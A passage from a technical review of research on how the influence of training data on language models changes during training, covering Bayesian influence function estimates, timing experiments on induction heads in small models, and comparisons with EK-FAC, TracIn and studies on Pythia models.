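| 3,000–3,500 | Falling quickly | No separate result reported |
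| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Falling quickly | Formed sooner, with the score jumping during the window |

With extra weight in the later windows, induction heads formed as early as step 5,000, about 2,000 steps sooner than in the baseline. Giving the same kind of data the same extra weight for the same number of steps therefore delayed or prevented the heads' formation at one time and sped it up at another. This is the strongest evidence that timing matters in a language model, because it does not depend on what the BIF measures or on the sampler being accurate.

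Lee and colleagues interpret the early harm as a sign that the network was not yet ready to learn from the data, but the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. Extra weight on repeats at the start may mostly help the network learn common word pairs. That would lower the loss on many repeated tokens without any copying, and leave less pressure to develop induction heads afterwards.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, also used a 3-million-parameter language model, but they changed the weight of induction data from the start of training instead of for a short window. More weight made the induction circuit form sooner, and less weight delayed or prevented it. The two studies selected tokens differently, so their results are not directly comparable. But if both hold, continued extra weight can make up for any harm it does early on.

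### How much the timing experiment can show

Every run used the same starting weights and data order, so the runs differ only in the window, and the window must have caused any differences between them. But with only one set of starting weights and one data order, nobody can tell how much the timing of induction heads would vary by chance, or whether an early window would prevent them in most networks or just in this one. A network with no induction heads by step 15,000 might also have formed them later.

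Lee and colleagues refer to five runs with extra weight but list six windows, and they give no separate result for steps 3,000 to 3,500. That result would be informative because the window lies between the one that made little difference and the ones that clearly sped up learning.

The study does not compare its results with runs that give some other set of tokens four times the weight in the same windows. Multiplying part of the loss by four makes the gradients larger as well as shifting them towards the chosen tokens, and larger gradients could disturb a network more at the start of training than later. If extra weight on randomly chosen tokens also delayed the induction heads in the early windows, the harm would have little to do with induction data. Larger gradients explain the speed-up in the later windows less easily, since the induction score jumped while the extra weight was applied.

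The experiment is also a weak test of whether engineers can use the BIF to decide when to use the data. The baseline's BIF mostly fell during this period, so ranking the windows by BIF gives nearly the same order as ranking them by step number. The rule "later is better" would have predicted the results about as well. To distinguish that rule from the BIF, the experiment would need a window in which the BIF had begun to rise again, but the last window ended at step 5,500, before the baseline had formed its induction heads.

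Another reason for caution is that the model in this experiment was small. The largest language model that Grosse and colleagues studied in 2023 was already more than 17,000 times as large. Part of the pattern may carry over to larger models, because Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerged after similar amounts of normal training in Pythia models of very different sizes. But they didn't measure how the models would respond to extra data at different times. Induction is also an unusually simple and general skill, with examples in almost every text. A rarer skill might have no clear window, or a different one in each model.

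Only the BIF provides evidence that the influence between left and right delimiters changes sign. The timing experiment tested only how one class of tokens affects one kind of attention head. Lee and colleagues did not give opening brackets more weight at different times to see whether the loss on closing brackets fell in one case and rose in the other.

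## How reliable is the measurement, and what have other researchers found?

The reversal between left and right delimiters is only as certain as the BIF is accurate in language models. Kreer and colleagues tested its accuracy by retraining networks. The BIF did about as well as the best existing method on small images but came last of three methods on a language model.

### Predicting the results of retraining

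The check uses the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain a network many times, each time on a random subset of the data, and record its losses on a set of test examples. They also predict those losses by adding up the influence of the training examples in each subset. The score is the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. It is 1 if the predictions put the losses in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing.

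Kreer and colleagues tested the BIF on images using a network with 2 million weights and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They retrained the network on 100 random subsets, predicted its losses on 10,000 test images, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. They mainly compared the BIF with EK-FAC, which approximates the classical influence function by replacing the Hessian with smaller matrices that are easier to invert. The BIF did slightly better with less data and EK-FAC slightly better with more, though the second difference was within the margin of error. Both did better than GradSim, which multiplies the two gradients.

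The scores varied a lot between seeds, but the methods largely agreed within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is an unreliable test or influence functions in general fail to capture the real effect of individual examples. The set-up may also have lowered the scores, because the influence estimates came from a network trained for eight epochs, while the retrained networks trained for only one. If influence changes during training, estimates from a later stage should predict an earlier stage less well.

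The language test used Pythia-14M, the same model as in the delimiter study. Starting from the checkpoint at step 45,000, the researchers trained the model further 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia passages. They predicted its losses on 256 other passages.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
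| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling in language models, and expect better samplers to close it. With images, the score was stable over a wide range of settings as long as the sampler had converged, but with language it was sensitive to them. Without an agreed rule for choosing settings, the researchers used localization strengths from 300 to 50,000 in their own language experiments.

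The tool used for the delimiter finding did poorly here, but the score depends on the influence of individual passages, while Lee and colleagues averaged over very large numbers of token pairs. Averaging reduces random errors but not a bias that all the pairs share.

### Can the BIF give the wrong sign?

A high score would not have shown that the estimated signs were correct either. If all the subsets are the same size, adding one constant to every influence estimate shifts every prediction equally and leaves their order unchanged. A method could therefore mistake weakly harmful examples for helpful ones and still get the same score.

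Leave-one-out retraining tests the sign of influence, and it is practical for small networks. At two and a half minutes a run, a thousand runs take less than two days. But removing one example from tens of thousands may change the loss less than a new random seed does. Retraining on random subsets avoids this problem because it changes much more of the data at once, and every run gives some information about every example.

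The BIF and EK-FAC sometimes give opposite signs for the same influence. Kreer and colleagues compared them on Inception-v1, an image classifier. For a picture of a lemon, pictures of oranges were helpful according to the BIF and harmful according to EK-FAC. They suggest that both may be right, because at a coarse level any fruit helps the network recognise fruit, while at a finer level oranges make lemons harder to pick out. The sampler's settings may determine which level the BIF measures.

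An invented example shows how this could happen. Under the Gaussian approximation, the BIF is minus a sum over directions. Each term is the product of the two examples' gradients in that direction, divided by the direction's curvature plus γ, the localization strength. Suppose the lemon and the orange have a gradient product of 1 along a "fruit" direction, where they agree, and −0.5 along a "which fruit" direction, where they disagree.

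| γ | Curvature, "fruit" | Curvature, "which fruit" | BIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 | −1/109 + 0.5/101 = −0.004 (helpful) |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | −1/10 + 0.5/2 = +0.15 (harmful) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 + 0.5/2 = −0.25 (helpful) |

The top two rows describe the same network and pictures, and the sign differs only because γ does. The bottom two rows share the same γ and gradients but differ in curvature, as two checkpoints might. The BIF can therefore change sign during training even though a small gradient step on the orange would help the lemon at both checkpoints. The step would help because the dot product of the gradients is positive (1 − 0.5 = 0.5).

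Such a reversal would not be an error, because the BIF does not measure the effect of the next training step. For the same reason, an engineer could not use the BIF's sign to decide what to put in the next batch. Lee and colleagues found similar trends for the delimiters with all the settings they tried, so the reversal probably doesn't depend on one particular choice of γ.

### Do other methods treat influence as static?

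The abstract of the paper by Lee and colleagues states that current attribution methods treat influence as static, which is true of the classical influence function but not of every method. TracIn, a 2020 method, uses checkpoints from throughout training. It multiplies the training example's gradient by the test example's gradient and the learning rate at each checkpoint, then adds up the results across checkpoints. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin, Lorraine and Grosse introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divides training into segments and estimates how a change in each segment affects the final network.

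In the body of the paper, Lee and colleagues make the narrower claim that most approaches ignore development, and they discuss TracIn and SOURCE. They still object that these methods add up an example's effects across training into one score, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose one example changes the loss on a test picture by −0.30 early in training and by +0.28 later, for a total of −0.02. An example that contributes −0.01 in each period has the same total, although it has little effect in either.

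Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the total can still be correct. If an engineer can only keep an example for the whole run or delete it, −0.02 is the number to use. The separate values become useful when the engineer can also choose when the network sees the example. TracIn already computes a value at each checkpoint, so a researcher could plot those values instead of adding them. Lee and colleagues therefore improve on TracIn mainly by studying how the values change, and less by being able to detect the changes.

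Other researchers had also shown that timing matters before the October 2025 paper. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) presents a way to estimate how the final model would differ if an example had been left out at a given point in training. Examples from early and late in training affected the final model more than those in between, which suggests that engineers could save computation by concentrating data selection on those periods. However, this result concerns the size of the effect, which could be large both early and late without changing sign.

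### Removing and duplicating influential text

Maxwell Adam and Jesse Hoogland co-wrote both the paper that introduced the local BIF and the one that used it to look for reversals. Both papers passed peer review at ICLR 2026, but evidence from other groups would carry extra weight. Two other groups published relevant studies of Pythia models in 2026, but neither tried to replicate the sign changes.

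Chen and colleagues looked for the training text that causes particular attention heads to form. They used EK-FAC, but replaced the loss on a test example with a measure of how well one head performs its function. They studied induction heads and previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one, in four models with 14 million to 160 million weights. Then they retrained the models through the period when these heads form, leaving out or duplicating the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total. Leaving out these samples delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

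This is good evidence that influence estimates from the middle of training can identify data that changes what a network learns next. But it supports EK-FAC rather than the BIF, and it doesn't show that the same data would have the opposite effect at another time.

The most influential samples for induction heads were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code, and were spread evenly through the training data. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from three other periods between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Samples from all three periods worked better than random ones. The induction score still rose when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the samples in the window.

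They conclude that induction heads form by "steady accumulation", appearing once the network has trained on enough text, and that influential samples make them form sooner. The replacement test changed where the samples came from but not when the network saw them, so it can't show whether timing matters. But if the conclusion is right, extra induction data well before the transition should make the heads form earlier. Lee and colleagues found that in their two earliest windows, extra weight on induction tokens instead delayed the heads or prevented them from forming.

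The two results may still be compatible. Chen and colleagues changed the data only around the time the heads emerged, and they duplicated whole samples instead of giving certain tokens more weight. They found that natural samples worked better when spread out than when concentrated, and suggested that a concentrated burst can disturb training. A similar disturbance could explain part of the harm from a short early window.

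### Which text moves a model towards its final weights?

The other study covers whole training runs and much larger models. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far each example moves a model towards its final weights. An example's contribution is the reduction in squared distance to those weights. If a model had one weight, now at 3 and ending at 10, a step to 4 would cut the squared distance from 49 to 36, a contribution of 13. A step to 2 would raise it to 64, a contribution of −15.

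The researchers applied this to 18 versions of Pythia, each with 154 checkpoints. The versions had 70 million to 12 billion weights and included runs that differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of their data. The researchers sorted the training text into 26 subject areas and compared the examples with the highest and lowest contributions in each period. Early in training, science and computing made up a large share of the lowest contributions, while literature did relatively well. Later, science and computing became more common among the highest contributions and literature among the lowest. This pattern was broadly consistent across the 18 versions, except for one run with known training problems.

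In the version with 1.4 billion weights, at most about 1% of examples had a negative contribution for most of the first 70,000 steps. The share rose to between 8% and 10% near the end, at step 143,000. A negative contribution means that the example moved the weights away from their final position. It doesn't mean that the loss on any other example went up, so the rise doesn't show that helpful data became harmful. Some increase is also expected as a model approaches its final weights, because less of each update points in a consistent direction.

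Nishida and colleagues also ran a TracIn-style check, which is closer to influence in the sense used here. For each period, they measured how well the gradients of training examples matched those of unseen text from four subject areas. The shift from literature to science did not appear consistently, and the results depended on which subject the unseen text came from. Their main finding therefore supports the idea that different data matters at different stages, but not the claim that one example's effect on another reverses.

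Their estimates are also least accurate early in training, when half of the shift takes place. They had to treat all the examples between two checkpoints as if the model had seen them at the first one. In the smallest model, the correlation between these estimates and exact values was 0.62 for steps 1,000 to 2,000, compared with 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000.

### Does the order of data matter for alignment?

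When Hoogland announced the October 2025 paper, he argued that alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, depends on training in the right order as well as on the right data. He also described the paper's examples as "mostly toy".

Engineers already make some use of the order of training data. Nishida and colleagues note that recent recipes for training language models increase the share of mathematics and code in the later stages. Hoogland's conclusion also requires that the order affect behaviour people care about and that the effect last until the end of training.

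The evidence on whether such effects last is mixed. The finding that early data has a large effect on the final model suggests that some do. But when Chen and colleagues retrained models with the influential samples either removed or duplicated, the models eventually reached similar induction scores. The change in data therefore affected when the heads formed more than how strong they became. None of these studies tested whether the order of training data changes behaviours such as honesty or refusing dangerous requests.
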